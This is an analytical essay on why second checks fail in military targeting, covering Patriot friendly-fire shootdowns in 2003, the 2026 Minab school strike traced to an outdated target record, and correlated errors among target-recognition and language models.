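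*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's semi-automatic and automatic modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An unsure operator who does nothing therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode. The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode.

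The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army at first told units not to use the mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to work through every step, and Iraq's Scud attacks in 1991 made the mode attractive. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, early in that war soldiers had no part in decisions to fire, until Patriot units switched to manual engagement. Hawley writes that the Army nevertheless came home overconfident and went back to relying on automatic mode.

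In 2003, a Patriot crew left its battery in automatic mode while taking cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The battery's radar mistook a US F-16 for an enemy, and the F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired a missile at it.

When a crew does stay at the controls, it has two operators. A vice president of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that in heavy fighting both soldiers have "exactly the same display up" and confirm targets together. The operators therefore have no separate inputs, like the two officers who carry out a nuclear launch order.

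### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen aboard.

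The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from personnel of both countries. It lists eight contributory factors, beginning with the classification rule. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

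The computer had applied its rule correctly. A second computer with the same criteria would have reached the same result, as separately written programs do when they share a faulty specification. McCarthy (2013) uses the case to argue for studying how parts interact, because accidents can happen even when no part has failed. Nancy Leveson supervised the thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*.

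IFF should have caught the mistake. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's Mode 4 had passed a check before engine start, yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew did not know that theirs had.

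The board thought the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely. That is true only if the Tornado could still have answered in Mode 1. If the power failure disabled both modes at once, loading the codes would have made no difference.

The crew could also have counted the missing reply twice. The computer had already used it to classify the track as a missile, so the missile symbol and the unanswered query were not independent evidence.

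The lack of a reply to a Mode 4 query was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile in any case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. According to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive, one reason seen in earlier tests was that aircraft transponders received so many queries that they became overloaded. If several batteries query one aircraft at once, they may all get no reply, and each could treat the others' failed queries as support for its own suspicion.

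Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30-day campaign, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If one flight in 100 had failed to answer IFF, one in 100 had flown like a missile, and the two were unrelated, about four flights would have done both. Crews would then have faced 13 tracks that looked like missiles and did not answer IFF, and four of them would have been friendly aircraft. The actual record was not far from this. Hawley counts 11 objects as engaged, two of which were friendly.

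The battery crew that shot down the Tornado also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters. It concluded that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

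The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove's figure of three minutes runs from the computer's classification to the aircraft's destruction. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had covered generic threats more than false alarms. The board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. More time with the same radar might have been enough to correct the error, but the crew could have been killed while waiting if the target had been a real missile.

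US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. The British list is more useful for designing a second check. A dead transponder should mean that one source of evidence is missing, but it was fatal here because the rule was so broad and the crew had so little other evidence.

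Accounts differ on how much control people had over the decision to fire. Hawley blames the reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns, and the Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol "largely automatic". But in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) describes the battery as semi-autonomous and says the operator accepted the computer's wrong label. The British inquiry also reports that the crew launched the missile. If so, a human approved the attack without catching the computer's error.

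### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This improvised procedure, a kind of confirmation step, was in force on 2 April 2003, when Patriot missiles launched at a supposed ballistic missile near Karbala killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his F/A-18.

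In Hawley's account, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

The standby rule failed because returning a launcher to ready also gave consent to fire at whatever target the computer had already chosen. If the director had needed to approve that particular target in a separate step, the order to return the launcher to ready would not have fired a missile.

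US Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs on several points.

| | Central Command's summary | Hawley's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the radar picked up | The F/A-18 itself | A false track, later put down to electromagnetic interference |
| What started the launch | An order to launch two missiles | An order to make launchers ready |
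| Why the missile went to the aircraft | The aircraft was the target | The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18 |

The summary does not explain how operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. Interference would explain it, and Hawley was well placed to know because the Army had asked his laboratory to assess what went wrong. But he published his recollection 14 years later, and it does not establish the source of the interference or what it affected.

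Theodore Postol, a weapons specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars in the same operating mode can create a false ballistic missile target when both track the same aircraft. He applied the idea to the Tornado as well, and told the newspaper Dawn that working data links would have shown that the battery's target was false. But the British inquiry found that the Tornado's own flight profile had met the criteria, which contradicts him. For the F/A-18, his idea fits Hawley's account but remains a guess.

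False tracks had also occurred in 1991. According to the Department of Defense, stray signals from radar aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars caused them until software changes and makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars solved the problem. Robert Riggs, a reporter who was with a Patriot unit in 2003, described operators seeing missiles that "didn't exist at all in time and space" (The Register, 2004). At other times, the system labelled friendly aircraft as missiles.

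An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### One observation repeated

According to Central Command's summary, one battery mistakenly reported a missile to the command centre, which then designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also identified a missile, and its operators concluded that it was heading for them. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

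Three matching reports justify more confidence if they are independent than if they share a source. Suppose the odds that a certain track is a missile are 1 to 100, and a battery is ten times as likely to report a missile when there is one as when there isn't. One report raises the odds to 1 to 10, or about 9%. Three independent reports raise them to 10 to 1, or about 91%. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the probability is still about 9%, although the screens and radio messages may be identical in both cases.

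The command centre's designation followed the first battery's report, so it probably added little. The second battery's report is harder to judge. That battery had its own radar, and the summary treats its detection as new. The summary does not specify whether the battery's operators had seen the command centre's label before they identified the aircraft. If they had, the label may have shaped their judgement, much as the lead pilot's question shaped his wingman's in 1994. Otherwise, two radars of the same type may have misread the same aircraft in the same way, or one source of interference may have affected both. Hiding the label from the second battery would then have made no difference.

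In this case, people at three posts made the same mistake within seconds, so human diversity seems to offer little protection when everyone works from the same kind of evidence. Scharre argues that diversity protects against mass failures because different people in the same situation may reach very different conclusions. He may be right about the case he has in mind, which is thousands of people across a battlefield.

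The Defense Science Board's main complaint about information was that there was too little of it. Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis air-defence system did not routinely exchange and match their tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". This fits the Tornado case. The F/A-18 case shows that connecting batteries to each other is not enough, because the operators there were connected and became more confident in a mistake.

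A different kind of evidence would have helped in both cases. For the Tornado, it could have been the schedule of returning flights, and for a supposed ballistic missile, a launch warning from infrared satellites. The Department of Defense notes that when Patriot batteries reacted to false targets in January 1991, national surveillance systems had given no warning. Requiring such a warning would have prevented those launches, but it would also have stopped a battery from firing at a real missile that the satellites had missed.

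### Three F-15s over Kuwait

At the start of March 2026, during its war with Iran, the US lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. Israel National News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had mistakenly fired three missiles at them after they appeared on local radar. All three pilots ejected and survived. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026), citing unnamed sources, also attributes the loss to Kuwaiti friendly fire.

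These are press accounts, not official findings. If they are right, a pilot in a crewed aircraft fired the missiles, so the incident is not direct evidence of how autonomous weapons perform.

The accounts also do not establish the cause. The mention of local radar does not show who decided that the F-15s were hostile, whether anyone queried them by IFF, or whether a controller on the ground ordered the attack. An Iranian drone strike had killed six Americans in Kuwait shortly before, which may have led people to expect another attack, but that is speculation. If one pilot did shoot down all three aircraft, the losses probably came from a single mistaken belief rather than three separate failures of identification.

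### What changed after 2003

The strictest change came during the war, after the F/A-18 was shot down. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. A second organisation could then block any launch, but it did not necessarily have separate information, because an Air Force controller might have only the battery's own track.

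Hawley thought the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat, since there is often no time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands. But Iraq launched no more missiles for Patriot to intercept, and no battery fired again during the campaign. The war therefore did not show how many mistakes the restriction would have prevented or how many real missiles it would have let through. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

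Britain concentrated on the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. Both measures were well chosen because they would tell a crew that their IFF was not responding while they could still follow the procedures for flying without it.

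The US Army's lessons-learned briefing urged crews to operate Patriot manually and avoid fighting in isolation. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and software and displays that gave operators more control. It also warned that future wars might require Patriot to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would make identification harder.

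Hawley reports that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions, and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and on how to question the computer's classification. But the Army did not make the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. US rules already required "positive human control", which in his experience could mean little more than having someone at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

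Scharre and Hawley both describe the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, tightly linked systems will eventually produce. This is a good reason to doubt that any fix will be complete, but the term makes these failures sound more unexpected than they were. Exercises had exposed the trouble with IFF, the 1991 war had produced false tracks, and in 1992 Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode.

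A lack of further shootdowns would be weak evidence that the changes worked. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, and it would take about 92,000 comparable sorties without a shootdown to show with 99% confidence that the rate had fallen. Tests can present crews with difficult cases far more often than a war does. Hawley describes operational tests of upgraded Patriot software in which crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

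## One outdated record behind the Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. People approved the strike, and there is no evidence that an autonomous weapon chose the target. But the US military's records still listed the school as a military site, and several of the people and systems that could have caught the error apparently relied on those records. An autonomous weapon with a second check could fail in the same way if the check relied on the same records as the weapon.

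The Pentagon had not published its investigation by October, when officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report does not appear to have come out since. Most of the public account therefore comes from unnamed officials who described parts of the inquiry to journalists, and from satellite images that newspapers examined themselves. The US government has not formally accepted blame, although The New York Times (2026) reported within two weeks of the strike that military investigators had found the United States responsible.

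Counts of the dead vary. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites Minab's general prosecutor, who in April listed 156 people: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed parents and rescuers, gives the same total in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), possibly from the same list. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157.

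Iranian figures were higher at first. Officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, and state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Aydogan (2026). In November, Iran's Press TV gave a total of 168 deaths, including 123 children, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Zee News reported that the Pentagon's investigators also put the number of children at 123. The earlier figure of 168 children may have been an early total for all deaths.

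### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, according to the news site SAN. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) found from later images that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and that the two had separate entrances by early 2016. The New York Times found that watchtowers near the building had disappeared. A sports field and play areas had replaced bare ground, and the walls were now blue and pink.

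The school was also easy to find online. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes years of online activity, which raises the question of how the military vets its targets.

An American intelligence analyst recorded the changes in a digital system in 2019, according to Zee News's summary of officials' accounts of the investigation. That system was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. Other people reviewed the building in later years, but they did not update the main database either.

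The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains that database, in which each potential target has a number and an agency assigned to keep its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA itself or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the war. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA. Aydogan, citing a CNN report from July, writes that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old.

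People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times that the DIA's coding still labelled the school a military target when Central Command received it. Central Command officers then used that coding to create coordinates for the strike. Investigators did not yet know whether the DIA had newer information that it had failed to pass on.

It is less clear what kind of military site the planners thought they were attacking. One of The Washington Post's sources said the building had been identified as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building or the planners had mistaken the school for the depot. Later accounts describe the listed target as an IRGC facility.

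### Maven and the commanders

Central Command's staff planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that collects surveillance, intelligence and logistics data in one place. According to The Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and issued coordinates. The US version ran partly on Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Officials told The New York Times that Claude helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

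Those officials also thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, as did the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Bloomberg's later account of the investigation, summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, gives AI a larger role, reporting that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

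These accounts are compatible. The record was wrong before Maven processed it, so the software did not create the mistake, but staff who expected a warning had less reason to look for mistakes themselves. The experiments on automation bias measured how often people accept a machine's wrong answer. At Minab, people seem to have treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the target was sound. This is harder to notice because the screen shows no advice to question.

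A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that US targets normally go to legal advisers and then to a commander, usually a three-star officer, for approval. Nobody has said publicly who approved the school as a target. In July, CNN reported that the targeting databases contained warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Three people familiar with the decisions said that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of them said the reason was "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

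The table sets out the checks that were available. Some entries are uncertain because the public accounts do not establish what each person saw.

| Check | Evidence it used | What it could have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| DIA's target record | Old intelligence about the base | An update could have removed the school from the list |
| Analyst's 2019 note | Changes at the site | Nothing, because it did not reach the target database |
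| Later reviews of the building | Unknown | Could have led to an update, but did not |
| Central Command's targeting staff | The DIA's coding | Could have questioned the target or asked for new imagery |
| Maven | Data from many sources, including the old listing | Could have warned staff at most, but apparently did not |
| Warnings in the databases | The age of the records | Nothing by themselves, since commanders could proceed |
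| Legal advisers | Probably the target file | Could have objected, if they reviewed this target |
| Approving commander | The target file and possibly the warnings | Could have cancelled the strike |

### Shared, missing and ignored information

The first failure was that several checks relied on the same wrong record. Central Command's officers based the coordinates on the DIA's coding. Maven apparently used the same old intelligence, and a lawyer or commander reading the resulting file would have seen the same description. This was a common-mode failure in the strict sense, because the error in that record compromised every check that relied on it.

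Adding careful reviewers does not help if they all read the same record. Suppose 2 of every 1,000 target records list a building as military after it has become civilian. If five reviewers each check only that the target file matches the record, all five will approve both buildings. If each reviewer examined fresh evidence and missed half of such buildings, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all five would miss a given building would be 1 in 32.

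The strike had a precedent in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was stretched thin.

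The analyst behind the 2019 note had noticed what the main record lacked, so this check did not fail together with the others. But its result never reached the people choosing targets. Similarly, in the Black Hawk shootdown, the crew of the radar aircraft had information about the helicopters that the fighter pilots never received.

Because the note was in a separate system, an error in the main database could not overwrite it. But a second check also needs a way to report conflicts with the first. The two systems could have stayed separate, with any conflict between them putting the target on hold until someone resolved it. Merging them into one database would have risked a later update replacing the analyst's observation with the old label.

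According to CNN's sources, the database warnings reached senior commanders, so the problem there was that commanders could set them aside. Under a unanimity rule, an expired record would count as a refusal, and nobody could approve the strike until someone had verified the site again.

The commanders have a partial defense. The warnings concerned the age of the intelligence and did not identify the building as a school. If hundreds of records carried similar warnings, most of those records probably still described real military sites, and heeding every warning would have made the first day's attack much smaller. Analysts could not update every record at once, and CNN reported that they updated mobile and higher-threat targets first.

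That order makes sense for finding the enemy, because the location of a missile launcher can be out of date within hours. It makes less sense for protecting civilians, because a missile aimed at a launcher that has moved may hit an empty field, while a former barracks may now be full of children. A building will also usually still be there next week, so commanders could have postponed many of these strikes with less military disadvantage than strikes on mobile launchers. They would have lost some surprise, and the Iranians might have moved people or weapons out of the buildings. The public accounts do not explain why this building had to be hit on the first morning.

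### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time available to finalise the target list. The strike rate does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because planning began well before the war. The Israeli military said that Israel and the United States had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists. The United States had also spent decades preparing targets for a possible war with Iran, and three people familiar with vetting told The Washington Post that the older ones may not have been reviewed again.

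Rechecking may not have taken much work compared with the rest of the preparation. If an analyst needed an hour to compare old and new images of a site, 25 analysts could check 1,000 sites in about a week. Difficult sites would take much longer, and the actual time per site is not public. But even a quick first comparison could have identified buildings with new walls and entrances for closer study. One of The Washington Post's sources said the military also added hundreds of new target locations in the weeks before the attack.

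The Pentagon had cut the staff who worked to reduce harm to civilians. SAN, citing ProPublica, reports that about 200 people once did this work, and that the administration had eliminated around 90% of the mission. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. Officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to Bloomberg also mentioned these cuts.

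A larger team might have caught the mistake, since it would have had a reason to look for civilians instead of confirming military targets. But nobody has shown that the team would have reviewed this site, and if it had used only the main database, it would have found the same military label as everyone else.

Official responses leave most of these questions open. A White House official told CNN that the United States "does not target civilians", which addresses intent but does not explain how the school got on the list. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. According to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald, he later told the Senate that the school was the only case of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes, although human rights groups and news organisations had found others.

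Cooper's assurance about human decisions may well be accurate, but people made the final decision at Minab too. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the company understood Maven's role that way, some of the people using it understood it very differently. After the strike became public, Palantir built tools to re-check the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people might miss. Such tools could be valuable if they can search systems like the one that held the 2019 note. Searching only the main target database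 may reveal no inconsistency, because an outdated record can be internally consistent.

### The review after the strike

A mistake like this is also a reason to recheck other records of the same age. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN sources who say that analysts finished the first two stages of a damage assessment within a week. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which DIA analysts study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened.

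Investigators interviewed people involved in the strike, but the sources said that Central Command restricted the results to a handful of officers. Commanders still attacking Iran might have used those results to avoid a similar mistake. A US official told CNN, however, that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed someone from outside Central Command. A general from outside the command led it and submitted findings in April. The official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years.

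An outside investigator is a sensible choice, but DIA analysts could still have looked for other outdated records at the same time. Central Command, which carried out the strike, also kept the report after April. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to a committee within 30 days of completion. That deadline would not help much if the Pentagon kept describing the investigation as unfinished, as it still did in October.

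### What a fresh look would have shown

When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite pictures of possible targets. According to Semafor, it is unclear whether anyone requested such a review for the school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that outdated imagery was common in operations but that the pictures a targeting officer receives are only the start of the work.

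Recent pictures would have shown a building with its own wall and public entrances, next to a sports field and children's play areas. Semafor suggests that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new pictures with old ones. That may be too generous, because a single recent picture would have shown some of these features, although a military base can have a sports field too. Comparing the pictures would have added the strongest evidence, that someone had deliberately separated the building from the rest of the base. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian, though the White House rejected its findings.

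The review would have worked best if a separate team had received the coordinates without the label, because an analyst who reads "IRGC facility" first may take the new wall for a security measure and the open ground for a parade square. The team would still have relied on the target file for the coordinates, but that would have done no harm here because the missiles were aimed at the same coordinates. An image of that location could have exposed the mistake whether the planners had misidentified the school or had meant to hit a nearby depot.

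The team would also have needed the power to stop the strike. Otherwise, commanders could have disregarded its report, as happened with the warnings about old records.

Imagery has limits as a second check. If a school opened inside an unaltered barracks, the building might look the same from above for years. Officers would then need to search for other evidence of who used it, such as the school's website, before the building reached a strike list.

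## Target-recognition models that share training data

The mistake at Minab began in a database entry that an official could have looked up and corrected, but a target recogniser has no such entry. It stores what it learned from its training images across millions of numbers, so a gap in those images is hard to find by inspecting the numbers. Two recognisers from competing suppliers can have the same gap without either supplier knowing.

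### How two suppliers end up with one gap

To build a recogniser, people label the objects in thousands of images with names such as "tank", "bus" or "rocket launcher". The model is a long calculation that turns an image into a score for each label. Training software compares the scores with the human label, adjusts the numbers in the model (its weights) so that that label would have scored a little higher, and repeats this many times. The developers then measure accuracy on labelled images that they held back from training.

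With this procedure, the model learns whatever features happened to separate the labels in its training images, not what a rocket launcher is for. It usually has to assign one of the labels it was trained on, so an unfamiliar vehicle gets the label of whatever it most resembles, sometimes with a high score. Developers can add an "unknown" label, but they have to supply examples for it, and those examples won't include a vehicle that nobody thought of.

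Two suppliers may download the same public images or buy labels from the same contractor, whose staff follow one set of instructions. An infrared developer may film scenes with infrared and visible-light cameras side by side and copy the labels from the visible-light images to the infrared ones. If both suppliers train on simulated scenes, a vehicle missing from the simulator's library is missing from both training sets. Testing both models on a shared test set can fail to reveal the gap if that set also lacks the vehicle.

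Many developers also start from weights that someone else has trained on a large general dataset, then adjust them for the task. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, studied this practice for two insurance companies, which worry about many customers' models failing at once. They report substantial correlation among models built on a common base. For these models, however, they compared average error rates on different tasks. That comparison can show that a weak base makes the models built on it less accurate, but not that two of those models would misread the same image.

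### A drilling rig in visible light and infrared

In a hypothetical case, a drone searches for truck-mounted rocket launchers and may strike only if two recognition models agree. One supplier's model uses ordinary video and another's uses infrared. Both suppliers trained their models on recordings from the same test range, where the army had parked launchers, buses, tankers and farm trucks, but no water-well drilling rig, which is a truck with a long steel mast folded over its cab.

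When the drone finds a rig on a country road, the video model detects long straight shapes above a truck bed, and the infrared model detects a hot engine and a long piece of cold metal. The closest label for both models is "launcher". Using sensors that rely on different physics doesn't help here, because both sensors have a clear view and both models lack training examples of rigs.

Suppose that 1 in 100 civilian trucks in the region is a drilling rig. Each model mistakes 90% of rigs for launchers but only 1 in 1,000 other trucks, and the two err independently within each group. Each model is then wrong about 1% of civilian trucks. They are both wrong about the same truck in roughly 8,100 cases per million, compared with 100 per million if their errors were independent overall. Tests on the range would be even more misleading if they included no rigs, because each model would err once in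 1,000 cases and multiplying the two rates would give one joint error per million.

If the infrared supplier had made its own recordings that included rigs, and its model then misidentified only 5% of rigs, joint errors would fall to about 450 in a million, even with no improvement in the video model.

Driving software has shown a gap of this kind. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes tests of several object detectors on images from faulty cameras. The detectors coped with most scratches and dirt on the lens, but some changes to the colours cut average precision, a standard accuracy score, to below 10%. None of the detectors had trained on images with altered colours.

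### Running the model again, or changing its design

The easiest second check would be to run the same recogniser again, since some models give slightly different answers each time. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models that handle both images and text each had three tries at following paths in a picture and listing eight colours in order. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42% and 74% of the time, although a great many wrong sequences were possible.

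A buyer might instead ask for a second model with a different architecture, meaning a different layout of the calculation. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, tested this with pairs of small image-recognition networks. They varied whether the networks in each pair shared an architecture, a method of setting the starting weights, and training images. They then measured the correlation between the networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks always fail together.

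For two checks that each err with probability *p*, a correlation of ρ gives

joint error rate = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

Dividing the probability that both checks err by *p*² gives a coincident-failure ratio of 1 + ρ(1 − *p*)/*p*. A given correlation therefore raises the ratio more when errors are rare. If each check errs 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint errors about twice as frequent as they would be with independent checks, and a correlation of 0.58 makes them about 58 times as frequent.

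Changing the architecture or the starting weights barely changed the correlation, but using separate training images lowered it, as the table shows. The last column comes from applying the formula to the published correlations and accuracies.

| Task and training images | Correlation of errors | Each network errs | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters, same images | 0.71 | 8.9% | 6.5% |
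| Handwritten letters, separate images | 0.58 | 10.3% | 6.4% |
| Small photographs, same images | 0.74 | 28% | 23% |
| Small photographs, separate images | 0.66 | 34% | 26% |

The networks trained on separate images had a lower error correlation, but they were also less accurate. As a result, the joint error rate barely changed for letters and rose for photographs. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on half of the available images, so it is unclear why accuracy fell. The comparison still shows why a buyer should not accept a low correlation as proof of a good pair.

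The architectures in that experiment differed by only one layer. Li and colleagues compared methods that had less in common, training them on 2,000 small photographs and testing them on 500. Two networks of a type commonly used for image recognition had strongly correlated errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of decision trees or logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Using a very different method can therefore make errors less correlated, even with the same training images. However, such simple methods usually recognise images much less accurately, so many of their disagreements with a good network would be their own mistakes.

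Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training the networks to differ by adding a penalty whenever one network favoured the other's wrong answer. A light penalty improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A heavy penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. Even with no correlation, two networks that each erred 28% of the time would err together in about 8% of cases, more often than the pairs trained without the penalty.

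The most worrying result for weapons is that the two networks' errors were far more correlated on the images they were most certain about than on those they were least certain about. The researchers sorted the test images into eight equal groups by the networks' certainty. In the most certain group, the correlation of errors was at least 0.99 in every arrangement, including when the networks were trained on separate images. In the least certain group, it was between 0.23 and 0.45. Requiring high confidence from both recognisers would remove many errors, but in this experiment the few that remained were almost all shared. People may have mislabelled some of the images that produced these remaining errors, in which case the networks were right.

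### Collecting the training images separately

Splitting one collection in half, as Gottschalk and colleagues did, leaves both halves with the same gaps. If nobody filmed a drilling rig, neither half contains one. Collecting images independently should help more, and *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) found that it did.

One study compared a standard image model with dozens of others and, for each pair, counted the images that only one model classified correctly. To limit the effect of differences in overall accuracy, it mostly used models that were between 74% and 78% accurate on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The count rose as the training methods diverged. New starting weights made the least difference, followed by new settings, a new architecture and a new training objective, and training on other large datasets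 made the most. A model trained on a separately collected dataset did better than the standard model on man-made objects but worse on nature.

The standard model was 76.5% accurate and its most different counterpart was 75.5% accurate, but combining them raised accuracy to 83.4%. The new data may not explain all of this large gain, because the models with new datasets often had new training objectives too. The combination also used both models' confidence scores instead of a unanimity rule.

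### Indirect evidence from language models

The largest studies of shared errors have tested language models. They offer only indirect evidence about target recognisers, because answering exam questions is very different from classifying a heat signature. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one type of military AI does not always transfer to another. The language-model studies are still useful because they cover many competing suppliers, whose models also train on overlapping public data.

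*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. For 349 models on another, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often.

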